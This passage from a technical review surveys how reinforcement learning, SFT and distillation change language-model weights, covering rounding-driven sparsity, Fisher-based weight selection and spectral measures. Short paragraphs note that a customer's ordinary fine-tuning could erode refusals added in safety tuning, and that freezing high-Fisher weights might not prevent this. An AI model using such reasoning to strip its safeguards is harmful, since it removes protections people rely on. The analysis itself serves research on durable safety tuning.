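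The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined were also nearly full-rank, with over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. Any weight matrix is a sum of pieces. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along one direction, multiplies that by a number called a singular value, and adds the result along one output direction. The rank is the number of pieces with a nonzero singular value. LoRA updates have low rank by design, but scattered changes have high rank almost automatically, even when they affect few entries. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has full rank if its only nonzero entries are the 4,096 on its diagonal, which make up 0.02 per cent of the total.

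### Whether the same weights change again

Mukherjee and colleagues found that two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60 per cent of their changed weights, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. When they varied the seed, data and algorithm together, 59 per cent of the weights that a DPO run changed had also changed in a reinforcement learning run from the same starting model, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. The weights changed in one run are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which weights another run from the same model will change.

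Retraining the starting model on the same data, with only the weights that full training had changed free to move, raised average accuracy from 40.3 per cent under full training to 41.9 for DPO, and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. The resulting weights matched those from full training in 94 per cent of cases for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME. Most of this match is automatic, because the frozen weights are the ones that full training did not change. If the DPO run resembled the released Tulu 8B model, frozen weights account for about 81 of the 94 percentage points, and roughly two-thirds of the trained weights matched.

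With a tolerance of 0.0001, the match rose to 100 per cent, but that tolerance is too loose to show much. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tolerance to ten models trained by reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. In eight of them, over 90 per cent of the weights appeared unchanged from before training.

As a control, Yu and colleagues also trained the same number of randomly selected weights. They used on-policy distillation on R1-Qwen, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 35.5 per cent after full training, 35.1 after training only the previously changed weights and 32.9 after training the random selection. The starting model scores about 27, so training the random selection achieved around 70 per cent of the full improvement. They tried only one random selection per model, but the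 three methods ranked in the same order in a second experiment, on a vision-language model. The choice of weights seems to matter, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on it.

### Correcting for rounding

A fixed tolerance works poorly for bfloat16 because the format keeps only two or three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1 per cent of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so two weights stored in this format pass the test only if they are identical.

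By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged. The cleanest comparison is between two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar mathematical performance, where the figures were 68.3 per cent for reinforcement learning and 18.8 per cent for SFT.

The corrected figures are still not fully comparable across studies. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8 per cent of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR, a model trained from R1-Qwen by reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues report 77.4 per cent for the same model, counting a weight as unchanged only if its two values were exactly equal. A likely reason for the difference is that DeepScaleR's developers published it in 32-bit format. Yu and colleagues rounded the weights to bfloat16 before comparing them. If Zhu and colleagues did not round them, their 0.1 per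 cent rule would have counted many changes that rounding removes.

Nearly all of the literal sparsity comes from rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, more of the shifts were large enough to register, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite separate work in which it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32-bit format. This agrees with the *SparseRL-Sync* run described earlier, where almost every weight changed at full precision. Reinforcement learning therefore changes most of the network's weights, but only a fifth change by enough to show in the stored file.

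After this correction, the total change is small, and the weights that change visibly follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from R1-Qwen with different data and reinforcement learning methods. In one middle layer, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The weights that changed in most runs formed stripes along rows in some attention matrices and along columns in another. Each row or column holds all the weights that share one input or output coordinate, so the visible changes were concentrated at certain coordinates in run after run. In a separate run, the stripes were present by step 240 and stayed in place through step 1,200 while more weights changed around them. Llama and Mistral models had similar stripes.

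### The three-gate explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by three constraints, which they call gates: a KL anchor, model geometry and precision.

The KL anchor limits how much each step changes the model's behaviour. On-policy training only reweights responses that the model already gives, so its target is never far from the current model. Zhu and colleagues prove that the KL divergence caused by one small step is at most about the divergence between the current model and an idealised version that favours high-reward responses. Methods with no explicit KL penalty are still limited, because they clip the ratio between new and old token probabilities. If the divergence is at most K, the quadratic formula from the previous section limits the length of the step:

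length of d ≤ about √(2K/μ)

Here μ is the lowest Fisher information along any direction the step can take. With K = 0.0002, the limit on distance is 0.02 if μ is 1 and 2 if μ is 0.0001. The anchor therefore restricts behaviour tightly but restricts distance only where Fisher information is not too low.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the model's geometry determines where the step goes. A short step can't change the structure of a weight matrix much. No singular value can change by more than the update's own largest singular value, and the principal directions, those with the largest singular values, can rotate only slightly unless their singular values are close to those of the next directions. Zhu and colleagues also argue that training avoids the principal directions because movement along them changes behaviour most. Their theorems don't establish this, because they hold for any update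 of the same size, including one along the principal directions. The claim that reinforcement learning works "off the principals" therefore rests on measurement.

Precision then determines which changes are visible, since rounding hides any accumulated shift smaller than about half the gap to the next bfloat16 value.

### Testing the off-principal claim

Measuring curvature directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used a substitute: they rebuilt each weight matrix from its leading singular directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Reinforcement learning visibly changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and the smallest weights more often. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in on-policy distillation. In R1-Qwen, the principal tenth of the weights received 5 per cent of the visible changes and the smallest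 tenth received 37 per cent. After SFT, the figures were 9 and 12 per cent.

Rounding alone would produce a similar result, because principal weights tend to be large and a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. The contrast with SFT also arises partly because the SFT run changed 73 per cent of all weights. The smallest tenth could therefore make up at most 14 per cent of the changed weights, even if all of them changed.

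Singular values are a better test because they do not depend on counting changed entries. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT changed them much more than reinforcement learning, which barely changed them. Yu and colleagues' measurements on models trained from R1-Qwen suggest that this difference is mostly because SFT moved the weights further. In the table, distance is the size of the total change relative to the original weights, and drift is the typical relative change in a matrix's singular values.

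| Training from R1-Qwen | Unchanged (%) | Distance (%) | Drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 77.4 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's responses | 26.6 | 0.83 | 0.018 |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 82.4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| JustRL, reinforcement learning | 34.4 | 0.50 | 0.204 |
| SFT on JustRL's responses | 28.9 | 0.72 | 0.014 |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 69.3 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

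Reinforcement learning often makes small, sparse weight changes that largely preserve the singular values, but not always. SFT on DeepScaleR's responses moved the weights 11 times as far as the reinforcement learning that produced DeepScaleR, and changed the singular values 9 times as much. Per unit of distance, the two changed the singular values about equally. JustRL is an exception. Its reinforcement learning moved the weights less than SFT on its responses did, but changed the singular values 14 times as much and left hardly more weights unchanged.

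Before training, Zhu and colleagues also used the theory to choose which weights to change. They let reinforcement learning change only weights that were small or not principal, about 74 per cent of the total. After 500 steps, the average score was 58.4, against 58.6 for full training and 56.9 for a random selection of the same size. Training only the principal half of the weights gave 55.4, and training only the other half gave 56.9. The differences are small but all in the predicted direction. Rounding may also contribute, because the model usually generates responses from a rounded copy of the weights, and small shifts in large weights have no effect on that copy.

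### The rotation experiment

The strongest evidence that the pattern comes from the pretrained weights is an intervention on Qwen3-4B-Base. An attention block applies a matrix V and then a matrix O. Zhu and colleagues rotated the output of V and built the reverse rotation into O to cancel it. In one layer they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units inside the block. Both edits change individual weights without changing what the model computes.

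They then trained the edited model and an unedited copy with reinforcement learning, and compared each with an earlier run. The overlap with the earlier run fell to chance level in the edited layers but stayed high in the untouched layers and throughout the unedited copy. The architecture, the training data and each layer's depth stayed the same, so the location of visible changes depends on the particular values of the pretrained weights.

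Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model's geometry steers training, but their experiment doesn't establish that curvature is the relevant part of that geometry. Shuffling heads moves weights to new positions, so an identical update would also land in new positions. Rotation mixes large and small weights; for example, rotating the pair 0.1 and 0.001 by 45 degrees gives about 0.070 and 0.071. A shift of 0.0001 changes a stored weight of 0.001 but is rounded away in one of 0.07, so rotation would relocate the visible changes even if training didn't favor low curvature.

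Yu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the overlap between runs comes from weight size. About 66 per cent of the smallest tenth of weights visibly changed in DeepScaleR, against 17 per cent of the others, and the figures for the model distilled from it were about 62 and 12 per cent. If weight size were the only thing linking the two runs, 27 per cent of the weights that changed in DeepScaleR would also have changed in the distilled model. The measured overlap was 52 per cent, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance if weight size is ignored. Dividing the weights more finely by size would raise the 27 per cent estimate somewhat. Weight size probably explains a good part of the overlap but not all of it, and some of the rest may reflect Fisher information, which the next section discusses.

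### Data, learning rate and optimiser

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the much larger number of weights changed by SFT mainly to the source of the training text. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run made almost no difference (68.8 per cent unchanged, against 69.8 with it).

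Yu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation, which gives guidance on every token, left 62 to 82 per cent of weights exactly unchanged in seven models. Sparse feedback is therefore not necessary for sparse changes. This helps to rule out the explanation that reinforcement learning produces sparse changes because it usually gives one reward for a whole response.

However, their comparison with SFT doesn't isolate the effect of the text's source. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher and made three passes through the data instead of one. Zhu and colleagues had already found that a higher rate removes most of the sparsity. Developers commonly use higher rates for SFT, so the gap does occur in ordinary practice, but it is still uncertain how much of it comes from off-policy text.

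The optimiser matters even more. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, with plain gradient steps for reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics and the longer of two response limits, average scores were almost the same, at 69.5 for AdamW and 70.0 for plain steps. But AdamW changed about 9 per cent of the weights, while plain steps changed about 0.01 per cent, roughly 800,000 out of 8 billion. The plain-step updates also lay in far fewer directions. Capturing 99 per cent of an update's squared size took 26 per cent of the available singular directions, compared with 88 per cent for AdamW.

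AdamW appears to change more weights than plain gradient steps do because it scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Adding this scaling to plain steps raised the share of changed weights to about 14 per cent, whereas adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, left it almost the same. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the scaling makes many small steps large enough to survive rounding. Most of the visible changes under AdamW were apparently unnecessary for the gain in accuracy. Which weights change therefore depends partly on the optimiser, so a forecast tested on AdamW runs may fail for plain gradient steps.

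### Changes as directions instead of entries

Counting changed entries misses coordinated changes across many weights. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) studied singular values and directions in models trained by SFT, either on instructions or on long worked solutions from a stronger model. Post-training multiplied nearly all the main singular values by about the same factor and rotated the input and output directions of each matrix in nearly the same way. In the models trained on worked solutions, the attention matrix O had larger factors than the others.

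This and Zhu and colleagues' statement that SFT distorts the spectrum can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Multiplying every singular value by 1.03 preserves the shape of the spectrum but counts as a 3 per cent drift. Yu and colleagues measured a drift of that size between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and R1-Qwen, one of He and Cao's main pairs. The total distance between those models was 12 per cent, so most of the change was in the directions of the singular vectors.

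The matching rotations may be less distinctive than they look. Any small change to a matrix mainly mixes directions with similar singular values, which rotates the input and output sides by almost the same amount. For comparison, He and Cao use a model with different pretraining, but a random change of equal size would be a more informative control.

Post-trained models stay close to their origins on a coarser measure, the cosine similarity between corresponding blocks of weights. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* covers eight configurations from four model families. Every weight matrix and vector changed during post-training, but the average similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. These results are compatible with most individual weights staying the same, since a matrix counts as changed if even one of its millions of entries differs.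 Cosine similarity is a blunt measure, because two blocks of equal size with a similarity of 0.99 are still about 14 per cent apart, nearly 200 times the distance that reinforcement learning moved DeepScaleR. It does separate close relatives from distant ones, as Qwen2.5-Coder, which the study classes as independently trained, scored only about 0.64.

### Equal distances, unequal damage

Several experiments suggest that the size of a weight change does not indicate its effect. Yu and colleagues kept only the top 1 per cent of singular directions in each update and rescaled the result to the update's original size. On one set of competition problems, accuracy with the edited on-policy distillation update was 41.5 per cent, slightly above the 39.4 of the full update. With the edited SFT update, it fell from 38.3 to 1.7 per cent, far below the starting model's 29.2. This doesn't prove that SFT's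 leading directions were useless, because the rescaling may have pushed the model too far. Those directions held a smaller share of a much larger update, so rescaling amplified them by about 2.6 times, against 1.9 for distillation.

Small parts of an update can also have large effects. Sun and Troitskii, in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, removed the directions with the smallest singular values from fine-tuning updates to three models. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on four classification tasks, but the models relied much less on misleading cues. On one task, the performance gap that these cues caused shrank by up to a factor of five.

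The KL formula gives a simple reason for such results. Equal changes to two weights can shift behaviour by very different amounts if their Fisher information differs, but a total distance counts those changes equally.

This limits what weight comparisons can show about safety tuning. If developers add refusals by preference training and a customer then applies ordinary SFT, the SFT will probably change nearly every weight that the preference training changed, and may move the weights ten times as far. This could damage the refusals, but they might survive if the changes hardly affect responses to harmful requests.

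*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports this mismatch for general abilities. Models that moved similar distances during training on a narrow task differed widely in how much broader ability they kept. Under fixed training conditions, progress on the task and loss of broader ability followed a single curve, and many methods meant to stabilise training mainly changed how fast a model moved along it. Moving off the curve required shifting the update towards directions with lower curvature. If refusals behave the same way, a fine-tuning service that just capped the distance moved would preserve more of them only by letting the customer's model learn less.

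## Tests of Fisher and gradient scores computed before training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a score computed on the starting model can predict where learning will take place, since comparing released models can show which weights changed only once training has finished. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has about 1.7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on about 8,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four runs with different random seeds, each of 1,000 updates, raised its average accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, from 22.7 to 56.4 per cent.

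### High-Fisher weights and large gradients

Before training, Zhang and colleagues estimated each weight's diagonal Fisher from one response to each of 800 prompts, and its gradient from eight responses to each of 300 other prompts. The top 1 per cent of weights by Fisher contained 47.4 per cent of the top 1 per cent by gradient size, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. In on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, the overlap was 36 per cent before training and 48 per cent after 20 updates.

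Some of this overlap probably comes from noise. A weight whose true gradient is zero still gets a nonzero estimate from 2,400 responses, and the error tends to be larger for high-Fisher weights, because their log-gradients are large. A high-Fisher weight could therefore rank near the top of both lists even if the reward did not depend on it. Comparing two gradient estimates from separate sets of responses would show how much noise contributes, but the paper has only one. The overlap may still be useful for forecasting, because real training steps are noisy too, with only 32 responses per update in these runs.

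The Fisher scores are extremely uneven. The published averages imply that, before training, the top 0.05 per cent of weights held about 80 per cent of the total Fisher, and the top 5 per cent held about 92 per cent. The explanation that Zhang and colleagues propose, described earlier, is that likely next tokens respond similarly when a weight changes. They also compared the model's own probabilities with a uniform choice from the vocabulary for low-Fisher weights alone (variances in millionths):

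| Weights | Model's probabilities | Uniform choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before training | 22.2 | 141.2 | 0.16 |
| Lowest 95% by Fisher, before training | 1.9 | 27.9 | 0.07 |
| All, after 1,000 updates | 10.7 | 242.8 | 0.04 |
| Lowest 95% by Fisher, after 1,000 updates | 1.2 | 34.2 | 0.03 |

Before training, the lowest 95 per cent of weights had an average Fisher about one-twelfth of the overall average. The uniform column also shows a fivefold gap, which accounts for most of this difference. The proposed explanation, closer agreement among the likely tokens, accounts for only the remaining factor of 2.3. Low-Fisher weights are therefore mainly weights that have little effect on the choice between any tokens, likely or not.

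### Training only the high-Fisher weights

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected the weights with the highest Fisher scores in the starting model, froze the rest and trained for the full 1,000 updates. They compared these runs with runs that trained only a random selection of weights of the same size. The share of the gain is a run's improvement over the starting model divided by the improvement from training all the weights.

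| Weights trained (%) | Accuracy, Fisher selection | Share of gain (%) | Accuracy, random selection | Share of gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.7 | 80 | 23.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 85 | 23.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 93 | 26.4 | 11 |
| 1 | 55.0 | 96 | 31.1 | 25 |
| 5 | 56.0 | 99 | 47.6 | 74 |

So fewer than a million weights were enough for four-fifths of the improvement. The highest-Fisher sets also kept 71 to 78 per cent of their members throughout full training, so the selection stayed reasonably current. By the end, the average Fisher of the initially low-Fisher weights was at most 17 per cent above its starting value.

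The distillation experiment gave a similar result on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Training only the 1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher scores recovered 99 per cent of the gain in average accuracy, while the random selections scored slightly below the untrained model. With 5 per cent of the weights, the gap was smaller, with Fisher selection scoring 26.3 per cent and random selection 23.8 per cent. These figures are less reliable because the test is small. The 1 per cent Fisher selection solved 55.0 per cent of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 47.5 per cent for full training, but this is a difference of only about two problems.

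Neither experiment measures how far each weight moves when all weights are trained. The first examines gradients at fixed points in training, and the second tests whether training only a selected set of weights is enough for learning. Zhang and colleagues could have tested the forecast directly by comparing the initial Fisher ranking with the total change in their own full runs. They also compared Fisher only with random selection, so a score that takes less compute, such as the size of the first gradient, might do as well. Both experiments trained models of 1.7 billion weights on mathematics.

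### Why random selections can also work

Adewuyi and colleagues found that training only a random 1 per cent of the weights matched full reinforcement learning, whereas in the table above a random 1 per cent achieved only a quarter of the gain. Differences in model size or task are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Their largest model had 1.5 billion weights, and they too tested it on MATH-500. They found the same in a half-billion-weight model learning to sort names alphabetically.

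The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.0000005 in every reinforcement learning run, however few weights they trained. Adewuyi and colleagues raised the rate in inverse proportion to the share of weights they trained, from 0.000001 for all the weights to 0.001 for 0.1 per cent of them.

A simple calculation shows why that works. In the idealised case, Adam moves every trained weight by the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient, so each step reduces the loss by about the learning rate times the sum of the trained weights' gradient sizes. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, of which 10 have a gradient of 1 and the others 0.01, for a total of 19.9. Ten random weights contribute 1 per cent of that total on average, so training only those ten needs a learning rate 100 times higher to make the same progress as training all 1,000.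 Training only the ten weights with the largest gradients makes about half as much progress as training all 1,000 at the same learning rate.

So the two findings are compatible. High-Fisher weights have a much larger effect per unit of movement, but other weights can achieve the same result by moving further. Unrestricted training normally uses one learning rate for all weights, so the high-Fisher weights should account for most of the early progress. But freezing the highest-Fisher weights to protect safety tuning would not necessarily stop later training from removing it, because the remaining weights could produce the same change in behaviour.

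This substitution has a limit. All 20 random 1 per cent selections that Adewuyi and colleagues tried on the 1.5-billion-weight model did about as well as full training or better, even though any two shared almost no weights. Selections down to 0.05 per cent came close to full training, but performance fell sharply at 0.01 per cent. At that size, proportional scaling would require a learning rate of 0.01, but the best rates they found were 0.001 and 0.004. A step of 0.01 can be as large as the weight itself, so the calculation above no longer holds. Training also collapsed more often with random selections than with full training.

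Adewuyi and colleagues argue that random selections succeed because only a few directions in weight space affect the model's output much, and each is spread over many weights. Any large enough random selection can then reproduce a useful update. They estimated that about 44 directions mattered in the smaller model. But training failed even with about 49,000 weights, a thousand times that number, so the number of directions doesn't predict how many weights are needed. An even spread over the weights would also be surprising if 0.05 per cent of them hold 80 per cent of the Fisher, as they do in the Qwen3 model.

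Results from training randomly selected weights are mixed on other tasks. Adewuyi and colleagues cite Xu and Zhang (2024), who found that a random 0.001 per cent of weights was enough for supervised fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, and an earlier study in which random selections failed on vision tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite Rios and colleagues (2025), who also studied random sparse training, as a reason to include random controls. The position of the trained weights has some effect even in reinforcement learning, where training only the first or last layer worked less well than training the same number of weights scattered at random.

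### High-Fisher weights and low-curvature directions

Zhu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning avoids directions of high curvature, meaning high Fisher information. This is largely compatible with the finding that high-Fisher weights account for most of the gain from training, because a weight can contribute a lot to the gain even if it moves little.

Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 100 and another has a value of 1, and their gradients equal the Fisher upper bounds of 10 and 1. The first-order gain from moving a weight is its gradient times the distance it moves.

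| Update rule | Distance moved, high-Fisher : low-Fisher | Contribution to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 10 : 1 | 100 : 1 |
| Adam, idealised | 1 : 1 | 10 : 1 |
| Largest gain for a fixed KL | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 |

Under Adam, the high-Fisher weight provides ten times the gain of the low-Fisher weight but moves no further. Zhu and colleagues counted only visible movement, and rounding hides movement in large weights, whereas the experiments with selected weights measure contributions to the gain. The last row shows the ideal case of their KL argument, in which the low-Fisher weight moves further.

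A weight with high Fisher information can still be part of a low-curvature direction, as w and a were in the toy network when their changes cancelled out. Ranking weights individually does not reveal such combinations.

It is still uncertain how often either explanation applies. Zhu and colleagues used large entries in the leading singular directions as a substitute for high curvature, and nobody has reported how many of those entries also have high Fisher scores. Computing both sets of entries for the same model would show how much they overlap.

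### Choosing layers by their sensitivity to a task

Ranking whole layers is coarser than ranking individual weights and takes less computation. *Where to Adapt Matters* scores each layer by averaging the empirical Fisher of its weights on the new task's training responses. In Llama models, the scores were generally high in the early layers, fell through the middle and rose again near the output.

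The study also offers a proxy for Fisher scores that needs no gradients, the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving a layer at the last token of the prompt. A value near 1 means the layer hardly changes the vector's direction. Across four models and two tasks, mathematics and code, the rank correlation between this similarity and Fisher scores ranged from −0.76 to −0.91, so layers that changed the vector's direction more tended to have higher Fisher scores. Computing the proxy on 100 prompts takes 2.8 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights.

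A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on a layer's Fisher that rises as the similarity falls. However, the bound includes a factor that can differ between layers, so a layer with lower similarity does not necessarily have a higher Fisher. The case for the proxy therefore depends on the correlations, which come from few observations. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the reported p-value of one in 100 million is much too small.

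The method then adds LoRA matrices only to layers with a similarity below 0.85. This table gives average accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics. It lists accuracy on mathematics first, then accuracy on commonsense questions, which test what the model retained. The elastic weight consolidation (EWC) column shows results for all-layer LoRA combined with the Fisher-weighted penalty described earlier.

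| Model | Before | LoRA, all layers | LoRA with EWC | LoRA, random layers | LoRA, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.9 / 27.5 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.2 / 50.9 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 62.5 / 29.1 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.1 / 39.9 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

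Selecting layers preserved more commonsense accuracy than EWC on all four models, with slightly better results on mathematics. Some of the benefit comes from changing fewer layers. Choosing layers at random gave 90 per cent of the improvement in retention over ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B, but only 16 to 39 per cent on the other three models, so the choice of layers matters there.

Some of these scores may measure answer format more than knowledge. Guessing would score about 28 per cent on the commonsense questions, and Llama-3-8B scored only 32.0 before fine-tuning. After ordinary LoRA training on code, its score rose to 61.7. Code examples are unlikely to have improved its common sense that much, so the original model probably had the information to answer many of the questions but did not give its answers in the expected form.

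The experiment shows that sensitive layers are good ones to train, but not that unrestricted training would change them most. It also does not explain why the model kept its other abilities. That depends on the layers' Fisher scores on the old tasks, which the study did not measure.

*MIXSD* (2026) provides more direct evidence about old tasks. The researchers taught Qwen3 models new facts, either with ordinary supervised fine-tuning or by training on text that mixed in tokens the model would have written anyway. Before training, they computed the empirical Fisher on 979 examples from five general-ability benchmarks. After training, they divided the average Fisher along each update by the average over all weights. If two weights have Fishers of 9 and 1, an update to the first alone scores 9/5 = 1.8 and an update to the second alone scores 0.2.

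This ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, while the squared size of the update correlated at only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. The Fisher computed before training therefore helps to predict how much damage an update will do, once the update is known. Each model had about 40 checkpoints from several training methods, so part of the correlation may reflect other differences between the methods. The Fisher also came from the same benchmarks that measured forgetting, so a developer would have to decide in advance which abilities to protect and have examples of them.

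### Attribution patching and skills that do not exist yet

Researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms often use a different gradient-importance score, attribution patching, which estimates how much each activation matters to an output. They run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with a key name replaced. Inserting one corrupted activation at a time into the normal run would measure each activation's effect on the output directly, but a large model has far too many activations for that. Attribution patching approximates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

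In the toy network, changing the normal input (x = 1, z = 0) to the corrupted one (x = 0, z = 0) lowers the activation from 2 to 0. The output changes by 3 for each unit of activation, so the score is 2 × 3 = 6, which matches the actual fall in output from 6 to 0.

The score can be misleading when the model cannot yet do the task. Suppose the weight a, which connects the hidden unit to the output, is 0 before training and will rise to 3 during training. The unit already responds to x but has no effect on the output, so its score is 2 × 0 = 0. Anyone who used that score to decide what to train would freeze the connection that the new skill needs. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that this is a general problem for methods that first locate the important parts of a model and then train only those parts.

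They try to estimate the score that each part will have *after* training. First they run a trial fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the data at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate, which changes the weights by a small amount Δ. Then they extend the change by a factor K:

future score ≈ current score + ½(S₀ + S_K) · KΔ

Here S₀ lists how quickly the score rises with each weight at the starting point, and S_K lists the same rates at the extended point. If the trial raises a by 0.03 and K is 100, the extended change is 3. The score rises by 2 per unit of a at both points, so the estimate is 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct. Real training does not follow a straight line, and nobody knows beforehand how far it will go, so Chen and colleagues average the estimates from ten values of K. The best range for K varies with the task, so it needs some tuning.

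They tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B. One version trained the top 20 per cent of individual weights, and the other gave larger LoRA matrices to components with higher scores. The table shows arithmetic accuracy.

| Basis for the selection | Individual weights (%) | LoRA components (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 43.8 | 76.4 |
| Scores from the starting model | 55.8 | 83.5 |
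| Scores after the trial run | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Extrapolated scores | 98.8 | 100.0 |

On logic problems, selecting individual weights by their scores in the starting model did slightly worse than selecting them at random (87.5 against 88.3 per cent), which supports the claim that such scores can mislead. Most of the improvement over these scores in the table comes from the trial run. Extrapolation added 12 points for individual weights and almost nothing for LoRA components. It helped more on harder arithmetic, with up to seven digits or six steps, where training has to change the model more.

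The comparison with full fine-tuning, which selects no subset of weights, is weak. Full fine-tuning should be able to learn arithmetic that LoRA learns perfectly, so its score of 15.7 per cent suggests an unsuitable learning rate. Chen and colleagues used the same rate throughout, but the best rate may depend on how many weights are trained, as with random selections in reinforcement learning. The language-understanding scores for their own method also differ by exactly ten points between two tables, so at least one table contains an error.

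Chen and colleagues also checked the forecast by comparing their 50 highest-ranked components with those of a fully fine-tuned model. A trial run on 1 per cent of the data gave more overlap than one on 10 or 20 per cent, while trials on one or two examples gave erratic results. The researchers suggest that a smaller change leaves more room for extrapolation and contains less noise. But the task was to complete sentences with the name of the person receiving something, which even GPT-2 can do, so the check did not test a skill that the model lacked.

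Chen and colleagues used only tasks with very short answers, often a single token, and they name this as a main limitation. A worked solution or an explained refusal has many tokens, and different parts of the network may matter at each one.

### Updating the forecast during training

If a short trial run improves a forecast, measurements taken throughout training might improve it further. In *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026) start with every weight trainable and regularly compute Fisher values for groups of weights. They compare each group's histogram of values with its previous one and call the difference "drift". They assume that groups with low drift have finished adapting, so they freeze those groups and keep training the others.

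All the experiments used vision models. In one image-segmentation model, average drift differed by a factor of 11 between the most and least active layers. The difference appeared after about 5,000 of 50,000 steps and lasted until the end of training, so early drift predicted later drift well. Which layers stayed active depended on the model and task. In an image classifier, the input and output layers usually remained trainable longest.

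Averaged over 19 image-classification tasks, the method reached 61.6 per cent accuracy while training about a third of the weights at a typical step. Full fine-tuning and Child-Tuning both reached 60.0 per cent. Child-Tuning is an older method that uses Fisher scores to select 30 per cent of the weights before training. Continual tracking therefore improved accuracy by less than 2 points over a single early measurement.

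Rostami and colleagues also tried other signals in the same procedure on eight of the tasks. Average accuracy was 82.7 per cent with drift, 77.8 with the size of recent updates, 76.0 with the size of the Fisher, 70.7 with the size of the gradient and 63.8 with random choice. But the runs trained different numbers of weights. Selection by Fisher size left nearly the whole model trainable on four tasks and less than a tenth of it on the other four, so its lower average may be due more to the freezing threshold than to the signal.

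Drift also misses changes in individual weights' Fisher values that leave the group's histogram the same. For example, if one weight's Fisher rises from 1 to 10 while another's in the same group falls from 10 to 1, the drift is zero.

### Fisher similarity between tasks

The scores so far describe one task at a time. A fine-tuning service may want to know whether training on one dataset will change the model in the same way as training on another. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) compares the empirical Fisher matrices of two tasks, using only the final layer, which turns activations into logits.

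The gradient has a simple form there. For each weight it is the incoming activation times the error on one output token, where the error is the token's predicted probability minus 1 if the token is correct and minus 0 if not. For two examples with activations a and a′ and errors e and e′, the similarity between the tasks is an average of

(a · a′)² × (e · e′)²

scaled so that a task has a similarity of 1 with itself. Two tasks can therefore produce identical activations and still have a similarity of zero, if their errors fall on different tokens. Sweeney proves that no measure based only on activations can detect this difference. The full comparison would need about 61 gibibytes of memory per task for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the method uses random projections to compress each task into a 16-kilobyte summary.

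In the main test, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on text from 100 domains and measured how much training on one domain improved predictions in another. Fisher similarity identified the best of 24 candidate sources for a target 45.7 per cent of the time, against 4.2 per cent for random guessing. A simpler comparison of activations did about as well, at 46.3 per cent, so the errors added nothing useful when the domains differed naturally.

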